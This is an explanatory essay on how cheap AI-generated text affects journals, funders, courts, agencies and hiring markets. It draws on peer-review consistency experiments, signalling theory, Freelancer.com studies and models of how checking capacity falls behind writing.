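# AI-generated text and careful reading in institutions

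## How institutions decide by reading documents

Journals, research funders, courts and public agencies make most of their decisions by reading documents that outsiders send them. Journals decide this way which papers to publish, funders decide which projects to pay for, and courts and agencies decide how to rule on cases. The people who decide have usually never met the author and did not see the events or experiments in question, so their decisions depend heavily on how well they read.

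Since late 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to produce the kinds of documents institutions use to make decisions in minutes with a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes and processes text, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers disagree about whether this leaves institutions knowing less.

### From arrival to decision

After a document arrives, an institution does four kinds of work to reach a decision on it. Screening is a quick look to decide whether anyone will read the document. Careful reading means reading closely enough to follow the argument and check the claims on which the decision depends. Checking means testing whether a claim is true, for example by opening its sources or rerunning an analysis. Deciding commits the institution to a course of action. One person may do all four in an afternoon, but some take much more effort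 than others, and an institution can cut back on checking for years before anybody notices.

At a scholarly journal, office staff first check that a manuscript has the required parts and fits the word limit. An editor then reads the abstract, skims the rest and may reject it without outside review, which is called desk rejection. Otherwise, the editor asks two or three outside researchers, whom the journal normally does not pay, to read it carefully and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor makes the final decision. Reviewers look for gaps in the reasoning, but few of them rerun the analysis or open every reference. A false but plausible number can therefore be published, and other researchers may find it only when they try to build on the work.

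Large computer science conferences use a similar process on a bigger scale. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, more than 8,000 reviewers read and scored papers in 2021. Above them, 708 area chairs ran the discussions and recommended decisions, 95 senior area chairs kept standards consistent, and 4 programme chairs made the final decisions, according to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

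A grant proposal goes through a similar sequence, except that the work it describes has not been done yet. The funder's staff confirm that the applicant is eligible and the budget adds up. Outside experts score the proposals, a panel often meets to rank them, and officials or a board fund the highest-ranked ones until the money runs out. Reviewers can check an applicant's past publications and preliminary data but not whether the project will succeed, so they tend to rely heavily on the written plan.

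Courts have less freedom to turn documents away. In a United States federal civil case, the clerk's office accepts a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) without judging its merits, as long as it meets the formal requirements and comes with the fee or a request to waive it. If the person cannot pay, a judge can dismiss a frivolous complaint early, which is roughly the closest a court comes to desk rejection. After that, the most attentive readers are normally the opposing side's lawyers, who have a strong incentive to look up each case and dispute each alleged fact. The judge, with the help of law clerks, reads both sides' papers, researches the law, and then rules, usually giving written reasons that a higher court can review.

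A complaint to a public agency, say about a bank's fees or a refused benefit, goes first to intake staff, who log it, see whether it falls within the agency's remit and pass it to a team. A case officer reads it and asks the organisation complained about for its account and records. The officer checks the complaint by comparing the two accounts, which can take far longer than reading it. The officer then upholds the complaint, rejects it or refers it elsewhere. Many agencies have to answer every complaint, including those without merit.

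Each of these institutions has a limited reading capacity, meaning the total time its qualified people can give to careful reading. New judges and expert reviewers are slow to find. Screening protects that time, but a person with three minutes per document has to rely on the author's affiliation, the format, and whether the prose sounds right for the field. LLMs produce fluent text, which is grammatical and in the expected style whether or not the content is sound.

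### What language models changed

Writing a decent complaint used to take an evening, and a grant proposal could take weeks. This effort is one kind of friction, a term for any effort, fee or delay that stands between a person and a submission. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan keeps a list of fifty activities in which AI has removed friction, including academic papers, grant proposals, public comments on regulations, insurance claims and freedom of information requests. One of the few per-item figures in the list is for sales emails at a Californian cybersecurity firm, where drafting time fell from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. That is a twentyfold reduction, but the figure comes from a sales magazine, and a sales email is much simpler than a grant proposal.

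In 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking new stories because so many submissions were AI-generated. As far as the editors could tell, many people had pasted the magazine's guidelines into a chatbot and submitted the output, according to *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), an essay by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier's blog.

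The best recent estimate of how much institutional text is now AI-written comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, an open archive of the public web, and used a statistical model to correct for the detectors' false alarms and misses. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that an LLM had written or edited. The share was 5.8% on .gov addresses (American government bodies), 6.1% on .edu addresses (mostly American universities) and 29.5% on .com addresses.

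Even the low figure of 5.8% for .gov pages may be a bit high. The same model estimated that about 1.8% of .gov pages already contained AI text in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, so some of the 5.8% is probably detector error, and the rise of 4.0 percentage points since then is a safer estimate. Pew Research Center counted the English-language pages that a detector flagged, without making a similar correction, and found only about 1% on .gov and .edu at the start of 2026. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) examined about 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. The average share of text that its detector flagged rose from near zero in 2021 to 5% for the American sources and 7% for the Chinese ones in 2026, but only four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant sign of AI writing.

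These numbers describe what institutions publish. The documents people send to institutions seem to contain more AI text, although the methods for measuring it are rougher. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examines complaints in US federal courts from people without a lawyer. Its measure combines three surface features that researchers associate with AI prose: sentences of even length, a high density of words that LLMs overuse, and a varied vocabulary. After AI tools became public, the share of complaints with this profile showed a net increase of 13.9% among those in free prose and 4.3% among those on a standard court form. The measure cannot show that any particular litigant used AI. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) combines earlier studies and estimates that around 10% of papers published in 2024 contain such text, with higher figures in the more recent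 studies. That fits a survey from early 2024 in which 9% of researchers reported using LLMs often for drafting, summarising or restyling text. The use of AI does not prove that a paper is bad or that a legal claim is weak.

### The baseline before 2022

Evidence from before ChatGPT suggests that experts did not always read documents closely or judge them well.

NeurIPS tested its own reviewing twice. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that went through the whole process. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The 2021 chairs repeated the test with 882 papers and got nearly the same result. The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), compared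 with 35.1% if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted, compared with about 77% by chance.

The reviewers did moderately better than a lottery. Some of their disagreement is also harmless, since many papers could have gone either way. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if a narrow yes and a narrow no count as agreement. Disagreement was greater over the top-rated papers. If the conference had taken only the papers that the committees picked for talks and special mention, one committee would have chosen 29 and the other 25, with 3 in common.

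Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the reviewers' scores, which they split into three parts: the part shared by reviewers of the same paper, each reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and personal opinion. Once they had removed the harshness or leniency, the other two parts were about equal in size. They also followed the papers for seven years. Higher scores went with more citations among 680 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, but not among 414 accepted papers. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. They admit that citations are a flawed measure of worth, and they warn that the experiment measures whether decisions are consistent, not whether they are correct. Two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly, even though they were using a bad criterion.

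Between these two experiments, submissions to NeurIPS rose from 1,678 in 2014 to 9,122 in 2021, but the splits did not become noticeably more common, which is evidence against the simplest worry about volume. The number of reviewers also grew, from 1,474 to more than 8,000, so there was a little over one submission per reviewer in both years. The pool of reviewers can grow this way when a field gains researchers, but not when the same number of researchers each write more papers.

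Reports that institutions write themselves have often found few readers. Doemeland and Trevino (2014), in *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, studied 1,611 policy reports that the Bank published between fiscal years 2008 and 2012. Nobody had downloaded 517 of them from the Bank's public document database, and only 25 had passed 1,000 downloads. Almost 87% had no citations. Yet where the aim was to inform public debate, the staff who led the reports rated their success at 0.83 out of 1 on average.

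Downloads are a poor measure of reading, and the World Bank objected to press coverage of the study on those grounds. The Bank's *Of report downloads and impact* pointed out that the clients who commissioned the reports did receive them, that the reports often reached other people by email or in print, and that the count came from a single database. Many of the reports dealt with narrow technical questions and were not meant for a wide audience. The Bank also surveyed its clients about 210 projects and got answers for only 113 on whether the work had led to a change of policy, regulation or institution. Clients said it had in more than three quarters of those 113. That share is probably too high, because the project leaders could choose whom to ask and many people did not reply.

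The United Nations has a similar problem with longer documents. Its secretariat published more than 1,100 reports in 2024, and those to the main UN bodies averaged around 11,300 words, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025). Average length had grown by 40% since 2005, mostly before LLMs could have contributed. Nearly 65% of the reports drew fewer than 2,000 downloads. About 55% of the resolutions and other mandates that the secretariat currently works under call for reports, which it has to write whether or not anyone is waiting for them. The UN cautions that a low download count does not prove a report useless. Its Secretary-General, António Guterres, has also said that "downloading doesn't necessarily mean reading," as quoted in NDTV's *UN Report Reveals That United Nations Reports Are Not Widely Read*.

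### Four tests of institutional epistemics

Institutional epistemics means how well an institution forms accurate beliefs, corrects false ones and uses its beliefs to make decisions. One can observe this by asking four questions.

An institution can partly check whether it still tells strong submissions from weak ones by having two groups judge the same submissions independently, as NeurIPS did in 2021. The two NeurIPS committees disagreed on 23% of papers, compared with the 35% expected by chance. If the committees became worse at telling strong papers from weak ones, the disagreement rate would rise from 23% towards 35%.

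To find out how often false statements get through to a decision, someone has to check the claims in a sample of decided cases. This is expensive, and institutions rarely do it. Agreement between committees doesn't show how common such errors are, since two committees may believe the same false number.

Institutions can measure how soon someone finds their errors. For a journal, this is the time from publication to correction or retraction, and for a court, the time until the other side or a higher court catches the mistake. An institution that lets in more errors but corrects them within weeks may be better off than one that lets in fewer but never checks for them afterward.

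A screener may give less time to a complaint from a person who writes badly, or in a second language, than to an equally well-founded one from a law firm. Quality and fair access can also conflict. An application fee, for example, might raise the average quality of submissions but shut out people who cannot pay.

### The argument for decline

The case that AI-generated text makes institutions worse at knowing things runs in five steps.

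1. The effort of writing limited how much arrived, and said something about its author.
2. AI has removed most of that effort.
3. Checking has not become cheaper at the same rate.
4. So institutions check a smaller share of what arrives, or choose what to check by cruder marks.
5. So more weak or false work gets through, and more good work goes unread.

Premise 1 contains two claims, and either can be false while the other is true. A long complaint form may reduce the number of complaints without giving any evidence of whether they are justified. A carefully tailored proposal may give evidence about the applicant (economists would then call it a costly signal) without deterring many people from applying.

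Premise 3 is about how long checking takes relative to writing, so it would still hold even if checking became much faster. For example, if writing became twenty times as fast and checking only twice as fast, an hour of writing would create ten times as many hours of checking as before.

Step 4 follows from the first three premises only if reading capacity stays roughly fixed and people use the easier writing to send more documents. At NeurIPS before 2022, capacity kept up, and some people will just send the same number with less effort. Step 5 depends on how good the old selection was. If reviewers could already spot poor papers but hardly rank good ones, as Cortes and Lawrence concluded, then the ability to keep out bad work is most at risk, and there is less to lose in the choice among good papers.

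Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Some say the effort that writing used to take was an unfair barrier and not worth keeping. Schneier and Sanders observe that the rich have long hired people to write for them, and that AI now offers similar help to everyone else. Others reject premise 3, arguing that machine reading, the use of AI to screen, summarise, review or check documents on an institution's behalf, can reduce the effort of scrutiny too. Still others conclude from download figures like those of the World Bank and the UN that many of these documents were never read carefully, so AI can do little to reduce the scrutiny they receive.

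## What the effort of writing told readers

The first premise of the argument for decline is that the effort of writing limited how much text arrived and gave readers information about the author. Effort is informative in this way only if it mostly deters people the reader would have turned down anyway. It can also deter the wrong people. In public services, a long form may mainly deter those who are ill or short of time.

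### Spence's costly signal

The standard account of sorting comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), an economics paper on how employers choose between applicants when they cannot see how productive each one is until well after hiring them. Employers have to go by visible traits. Applicants cannot control some of these, such as age, which Spence calls indices. They can acquire others, such as education, at a cost, and Spence calls these signals. A signal separates good applicants from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less. Spence counts time and mental strain as costs, along with money.

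Suppose a job is worth 2 to an applicant, and the employer hires only people who send a letter tailored to the post. On the same scale, the effort of writing the letter is 1 for a strong applicant and 3 for a weak one. A strong applicant gains 2 − 1 = 1 by writing, and so writes. A weak applicant would lose 1, and so doesn't. The employer therefore hires only strong applicants, even though writing the letter hasn't made anyone better at the job.

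Now suppose AI cuts the effort of writing the letter to a tenth for both applicants, to 0.1 for the strong one and 0.3 for the weak one. The strong applicant then gains 1.9 and the weak one 1.7, so both write, and the employer can't tell them apart. The weak applicant's letter still takes three times as much effort, but the employer can tell them apart only if the job is worth more than the strong applicant's effort and less than the weak one's. Spence likewise says that a difference in cost, which here is effort, is necessary for signalling but not sufficient.

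The employer could respond by asking for ten times as much, which would bring the costs back to 1 and 3. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) suggests that something like this can happen. In its model, workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. The market can still sort them, but purchases by weaker workers raise the standard that stronger ones have to beat, so the most able, who buy nothing, can end up working harder than before AI. As AI becomes very cheap, the sorting stops working, effort falls to nothing, and no one gains by standing out.

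Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, adds that AI saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones. Over some range, a weak applicant with AI can produce a better letter with less effort than a strong applicant without it. A slightly better letter then doesn't show that the applicant is stronger, and a much better one may take the strong applicant more effort than recognition is worth, in which case strong and weak applicants send the same letter. Vaccari suggests relying instead on evidence that AI is less able to supply, such as supervised work trials, but an institution can run only a limited number of them.

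Letters can also be improved only so far. Once a letter addresses every point in the job post, the applicant has little left to add, and the employer can't ask for anything harder without changing the format.

Applicants may have to keep writing letters that no longer help employers. If employers assume that anyone who doesn't send one is a weak candidate, everyone sends one. Spence showed that a job requirement can persist this way without giving employers any information. The economist Judd Kessler, whom Narayanan cites in his list of lost frictions, says that tailored cover letters used to show both writing ability and interest in the job, and that AI has made both easy to imitate.

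Losing a signal is not always bad. In one of Spence's examples, education teaches nothing useful, and half the applicants produce 1 while the other half produce 2. An employer who can't tell them apart pays everyone 1.5. Once education works as a signal, the less productive half get 1, and the more productive half get 2 but spend more than 0.5 on education, so everyone is worse off. How much institutions have lost therefore depends on how well the effort of writing sorted people and how much of a burden it was on them.

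### Proposals on Freelancer.com

The most detailed evidence comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. The platform shared its click records as well as the proposals, so Galdin and Silbert could also see how long freelancers spent on them.

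To measure tailoring, they had an LLM answer nine questions about each proposal, scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about the particular job, such as whether the freelancer had clearly read the post and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered general quality, such as clear English and evidence of relevant experience. The five job-specific answers counted double, but were set to zero if the freelancer had sent almost the same text to another employer. Total scores ranged from 0 to 18 and averaged 5.2 before ChatGPT. In a small sample, the gap between the LLM's scores and a human reader's was no larger than the gap between two human readers' scores.

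Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a freelancer's first click on a job post and the submission of the proposal. Before ChatGPT, the average was only about a minute and a half, but freelancers who took longer wrote more tailored proposals. This held even when Galdin and Silbert compared proposals by the same person. Among freelancers who got the job, those who had spent longer on the proposal were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

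Before ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay more for freelancers who tailored their proposals to the job. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between a proposal's score and the average) raised a freelancer's chances as much as a price cut of about $26. Nearly all of this came from the job-specific questions in the scoring. One standard deviation on those was worth $27, compared with about $7 for general quality. These employers put little value on fluent text alone.

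By spring 2024, the value of a better proposal had fallen from $26 to about $15. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool averaged a score of 11.9, more than double the old figure, and those that took longer to write scored lower. The score no longer predicted whether a freelancer would finish with five stars, although the time spent still did. The spread of scores had widened, so employers could still see which proposals were more tailored, but they could no longer learn much about the freelancer from this.

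The average time per application fell from about 1.5 minutes to 1.1. This looks more like the collapse in Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model than the earlier stage, in which the most able people work harder to stay ahead, although the average could hide some very able freelancers who put in more work.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) covers PHP programming and internet marketing jobs on the same platform, Freelancer.com, over eight months in 2023. In April of that year, the site gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter for a specific job. Employers could not see who had used it. The study compared freelancers who had the button with those who didn't, and measured tailoring more simply, by how closely the words of a letter matched those of the job post. Access made letters more tailored, especially for freelancers who had previously written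 generic ones. This narrowed the gap between good and bad letter writers, which makes letters less useful as a signal.

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (an employer opening a private chat with the applicant) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers who had hired on the platform before reacted more strongly than newcomers. The change also hurt people who didn't use the button. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% among letters written without it and by 70% among letters written with it. Some applicants who didn't use the button may have used ChatGPT instead. But if employers can't tell who wrote a letter, they will also discount the ones that people wrote themselves.

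Freelancers sent over three quarters of the AI letters within a minute of requesting them. About three extra minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. Cui and colleagues warn that the editing may not have caused the higher chance, since people probably edit more when they are already more likely to get an offer. The result fits Galdin and Silbert's finding that time spent still predicted good work after LLMs arrived.

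The two studies use the same platform and overlap in time, so their agreement is weaker support than two separate markets would give. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote applications and pitches, and employers and start-up investors judged them. According to Columbia Business School, more than 1,100 people took part, and each candidate or entrepreneur wrote four submissions. Giving the writers access to ChatGPT made the evaluators 4% to 9% less accurate at picking out the skilled people. That loss is modest, and much smaller than the halving of the link between tailoring and callbacks, but the two figures measure different things, and a reader can stop relying on one clue and still choose nearly as well as before.

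### Fewer applications, or better ones?

The Freelancer.com studies are less clear on volume. Galdin and Silbert found that the average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. They estimate from click records that employers seriously considered about 12 before and 17 afterwards. But this is only a before-and-after comparison, and much of the rise came from new applicants. The number of freelancers applying rose by almost half, while applications per freelancer rose by less than a quarter. Being able to write with an LLM may have attracted some of the newcomers, but other things may have too.

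Cui and colleagues saw no large increase in applications after the AI button appeared on Freelancer.com. They suggest that the platform's bidding limits may explain this, since free members could bid only 6 times a month and members on the two cheapest paid plans 50 or 100 times. If so, effort was not the only thing holding down the number of applications. At least on this platform, the evidence that effort sorted authors is much better than the evidence that it limited their numbers.

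### A simulated market without signals

Other things besides writing changed after 2022, including freelancers' productivity and the tasks employers wanted to hand out, so this evidence doesn't show who would get the jobs if proposals gave employers no information. To isolate the effect of informative proposals, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market before ChatGPT and used it to simulate the same market without them.

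In the model, each freelancer has an ability and a cost of doing the job, both hidden from the employer, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. Able freelancers find it easier to write a good proposal. Galdin and Silbert inferred the abilities and costs that best explain the prices, efforts and hiring decisions in the data. On these estimates, employers would pay about $52 more for a freelancer one standard deviation higher in ability, and the correlation between ability and the proposal's score was 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match.

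In a simulated market without proposals, employers chose freelancers on price and on visible traits such as reputation and country. They hired the top fifth of freelancers by ability 19% less often and the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so once they could no longer prove their ability, cheaper and less able freelancers undercut them. Average wages fell by 5% and the total benefit to freelancers by 4%. Employers were hardly affected, because they paid less for the weaker freelancers they hired. The combined benefit to both sides fell by only 1%.

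The model predicts these hiring changes if LLMs make proposals completely useless and change nothing else. Nobody has observed them, and the real market had not reached that point in 2024, when employers still valued a better proposal at $15. The model also infers ability, because the data include no separate test of it. The 19% and 14% therefore depend on the model's assumptions, one of which is that freelancers who put in more effort are more able on average. The direction of the change is more certain than its size.

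### Polished prose in scientific papers

Scientific papers are a harder case because a reviewer has much more to go on than the prose, but the prose does seem to have carried some information. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law), covering January 2018 to June 2024. To detect LLM use, they compared the words in each abstract with those in older, human-written abstracts and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of those older abstracts.

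After their first paper with signs of LLM use, researchers posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar researchers without such signs. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, ranging from 43% on arXiv to 89% on bioRxiv. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it was 24% on arXiv and 46% on SSRN. This is what one would expect if difficulty writing in English had been holding back people who had research to report.

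Kusumegi and colleagues then asked whether papers with more complex prose, meaning longer sentences and words, tended to be better. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance in papers with them. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, and it held for promotional language too.

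Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complicated LLM prose often covers for weak research. Another possibility is that reviewers recognise the style and mark it down regardless of the research. They also acknowledge that the detector misses authors who heavily edit what the LLM writes, so careless use is probably overrepresented among the papers it flags. The reversal may mostly apply to authors who paste in text without much thought. The practical result for an editor is similar, though, because polished and complicated prose is no longer a good reason to expect a good paper.

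The study also does not establish that LLMs caused the rise in output. Researchers chose whether to use LLMs, and someone about to write a lot of papers has more reason to start. The detector can flag authors only after they post a paper, so their measured date of adoption depends partly on how much they publish. And more papers do not always mean worse science. Authors who took up LLMs also cited more books and somewhat newer and less-cited work, which suggests that some of them were reading more widely.

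### Was the old signal worth keeping?

Equally able people have never found writing equally hard. Someone who writes in a second language spends more time on a letter for reasons unrelated to the job. Suppose a strong applicant needs 1 unit of effort to think about the job and another 1.5 to write in English, but the job is worth only 2 units to them. They give up, and the employer misses a good candidate. If AI removes only the effort of writing in English, this person applies, while a weak applicant, who needs 3 units for the thinking alone, still doesn't. The letter is then a better guide to ability than before. If AI does the thinking as well, everyone applies, and the employer can't tell strong applicants from weak ones by their letters.

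Some evidence supports this objection. Cowgill and colleagues found that ChatGPT made evaluators less accurate overall but more accurate about applicants from non-English-speaking countries. In their model, AI can increase or reduce screening mistakes, depending on whether it improves experts' or non-experts' submissions more. So the objection is right about language, but it gives no reason to welcome a tool that also makes applicants appear to understand the job, as the Freelancer.com button did.

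Money and spare time also distorted the old signal. Schneier and Sanders point out that the rich have long paid others to write for them. This probably matters little on Freelancer.com, where the average winning bid was about $110 and a proposal took two minutes. It matters more for a college essay or a large grant, where professional help is worth the price. The Freelancer.com results are therefore a poor guide to how much colleges and grant funders have lost, since their old signal may have been worse to begin with.

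Galdin and Silbert distinguish between writing to persuade and writing to inform. A freelancer competing with sixty others wants the most impressive proposal possible, whether or not it is accurate. In a less crowded market, the same freelancer might use an LLM to explain which jobs would suit them, and both the freelancer and the client would benefit. Similarly, a complaint to an agency is useful to the case officer if it sets out the facts clearly, even if it took no effort to write.

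Readers can use other evidence when writing tells them less. When cover letters became less useful, employers on Freelancer.com turned to work history. Cui and colleagues found that the link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which the platform calculates from past jobs and reviews, grew 22% stronger. The share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire and a finished project did not change, and neither did wages. These results suggest that hiring worked about as well as before, at least for the first few months.

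Freelancer.com coped partly because it keeps unusually good records of freelancers' past work. Cui and colleagues point out that first-time job seekers and college applicants have no such history, so the people choosing between them have less to go on. Even on Freelancer.com, reputation was a weak substitute for the proposal. All else equal, employers valued a freelancer with a high reputation about $87 more than one who had never won a job there. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible traits explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, which in their model means whatever a freelancer could show through a proposal. Among freelancers with similar records, the proposal had been the main way to find the good ones.

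The switch to track records therefore hurts able newcomers most. Kusumegi and colleagues expect something similar in science. If editors can no longer use the prose as a shortcut for judging papers, they may rely more on the author's reputation and university, which would undo some of what researchers who don't write English easily have gained from LLMs.

Spence's paper also shows how such a bias could last. He imagines men and women who are equally productive on average, and an employer who expects 1.1 units of education from a productive man and 1.9 from a productive woman. Productive men then get 1.1 units and productive women get 1.9. Everyone the employer hires as productive is productive, so the employer never sees a reason to change. An editor who asks for stronger evidence from unknown universities than from famous ones could be in the same position, because the papers accepted from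 unknown universities would all be good.

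## What follows when writing is cheaper than checking

We can no longer tell much about an author from their prose, which would matter less if institutions could check everything they receive. But according to premise 3 and step 4 of the argument for decline, checking has not kept pace with writing, so institutions check a smaller share of what arrives or choose by cruder signs. The economist Herbert Simon described the underlying problem in a 1971 essay: "A wealth of information creates a poverty of attention," so people have to decide carefully where to direct it (quoted in Deeshaa, *Herbert Simon — Information consumes attention*, 2015).

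If a journal's reviewers can check 100 papers a month and submissions rise from 100 to 200, they can check at most half. It is harder to predict which papers will go unchecked and whether the journal's readers will end up knowing less. Several researchers published mathematical models of this in 2026. The models mostly use invented numbers, so they can test whether the argument follows from its assumptions but not how large the effects are.

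### Ignore, check or trust

In Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, the economist Wolfgang Kuhle models readers who choose what to do with each paper on the basis of the author's reputation. Reputation, written r here, is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A correct result is worth V to a reader who uses it, and a false one does damage D. The reader has three options:

- Ignore the paper, and gain nothing.
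- Trust it without checking, and gain rV − (1 − r)D on average.
- Check it at a cost c and use it only if it is correct, and gain rV − c on average.

Checking is better than ignoring when rV > c, or r > c/V. It is better than trusting when the damage it prevents, (1 − r)D, is more than c, or r < 1 − c/D. Readers therefore check only authors with middling reputations.

Suppose V is 1, D is 2 and c is 0.3. The cutoffs are then 0.30 and 0.85. The reader ignores an author with a reputation of 0.2, because a check would find a usable result one time in five, which is worth 0.2 on average, less than c. The reader trusts an author with a reputation of 0.9 without checking, because one paper in ten is false and a check would prevent only 0.2 of damage on average, which is also less than c.

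The term c is the value of spending the hours a check takes on another paper instead. It rises when more papers are waiting, even though a check takes no longer. If readers have time to check everything, c is zero.

Authors in the model gain something from every paper they write, such as another line on a CV, and something more if readers use it. When writing gets cheaper, they write more. Suppose that both benefits are 1, that reputations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that readers have time to check one unit of papers. That is as many papers as authors write when the cost of writing is 1.5. As the cost falls, the model gives these results:

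| Cost of writing | Papers written | Reputations checked | Share of papers checked | False papers, as a share of papers used | Share of correct papers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | all | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.87 | 1.7 | 0.30 to 0.85 | 59% | 3% | 5% |
| 0.41 | 3.5 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 29% | 8% | 15% |
| 0.17 | 8.3 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 12% | 13% | 23% |
| close to 0 | unlimited | almost none | close to 0% | 17% | 29% |

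In Kuhle's model, when the cost of writing falls from 0.87 to 0.41, readers go from checking an author with a reputation of 0.4 to ignoring them, and from checking an author with a reputation of 0.8 to trusting them. When writing is almost free, readers use every paper by authors with reputations above two thirds and none by authors below that. Kuhle compares this sorting by reputation to a journal that rejects outsiders without review, sends authors of middling reputation to referees, and accepts established authors without review.

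Both halves of step 5 hold in this example, since more false work gets through and more good work goes unread. But readers also use more good work in total. As the cost of writing falls from 1.5 to 0.17, the number of correct papers in use rises from about 0.56 units to 3.7, while the number of false ones rises from zero to 0.55. Readers are better off overall, even though a false paper does twice as much harm as a correct one does good.

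They are better off because, in the model, using a paper takes no time and the eighth correct paper is worth as much as the first. These assumptions may be roughly right for a researcher who looks up individual results, but they do not fit a journal with a fixed number of pages or a funder with a fixed budget. These institutions can accept only so much, so the proportion that is sound matters more to them than the total.

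The most extreme rows are also far from anything observed so far. Researchers who took up LLMs posted between 36% and 60% more papers than similar researchers, which is closer to the second row than the fourth. Writing the text is only part of the work behind a paper, and experiments still take as long as they did before. Kuhle allows for this later in the paper by adding a separate cost of independent work that AI does not reduce.

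### When the squeeze reverses

In Kuhle's model, the outcome depends only on the time available for checking, multiplied by the cost of writing and divided by the time each check takes. If the cost of writing halves, readers can keep up by spending twice as much time checking or by checking twice as fast. With a fixed amount of checking time, the range of authors they check grows only if the time per check falls proportionally more than the cost of writing.

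Kuhle illustrates this with readers who at first check about half of all papers. If writing takes half the effort and each check takes a quarter of the time, they can check every paper. In the example from the start, writing becomes twenty times as fast and checking only twice as fast, so the ratio of writing time to checking time falls to a tenth of what it was. Readers who could barely check every paper before would now check about 11%.

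Writing can take less effort than checking for one part of a paper but not for another. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (Fourie, 2026) separates checks that follow rules, which a machine can run on any number of papers, from judgments that still need an expert. Software can rerun an analysis or look for inconsistent numbers, but someone still has to decide whether the analysis answers the question. Authors can run the same software before they submit and fix whatever it flags without improving the research, so a journal learns less from a paper passing the check.

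Readers can also save time by asking an AI model to summarise the literature, but Kuhle shows that these summaries fail if too many papers share the model's mistakes.

### How overload feeds on itself

Kuhle assumes that readers check equally well however busy they are. The biologist Carl Bergstrom and the statistician Kevin Gross drop that assumption in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (2026). They describe an elite journal with room for a fixed share of a field's papers. Each author has a rough idea of how good their paper is and submits it if the chance of acceptance justifies the trouble. Reviewers score the submissions imperfectly, and the journal accepts the highest-scoring papers until it is full.

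Much of the sorting therefore happens before any reviewer sees a paper. Suppose a journal can publish 20% of all papers, and publication there is worth five times what an author gives up to submit. An author will then submit if the chance of acceptance is at least one in five. If authors knew exactly how good their papers were and reviewers made no mistakes, authors would submit only the best 20% of papers. If reviewers picked papers at random, authors would submit every paper, because each would have a one in five chance. The reviewers would then have five times as much work, and their reviews would give the journal no information about quality.

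Real reviewing falls between these extremes, and a feedback loop can push it towards the second:

1. More submissions arrive, so editors ask good reviewers to do more or turn to less qualified ones.
2. Reviews become less accurate.
3. Authors of weaker papers now have a better chance, so more of them submit.

The loop makes any initial increase larger. It also makes a temporary surge last longer, because reviews stay less accurate for a while after the surge passes. In the cases Bergstrom and Gross work through, submissions settle at a higher level and do not grow without end.

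The model does not include AI-written papers, and it fixes the total number of papers. But AI can be represented as a reduction in the cost of submission, which includes the cost of preparing the manuscript. Only the ratio between the reward for publication and the cost of submission matters, so halving the cost has the same effect as doubling the reward. AI cannot remove the whole cost, however, because an author who tries the elite journal also gives up the chance to publish elsewhere immediately.

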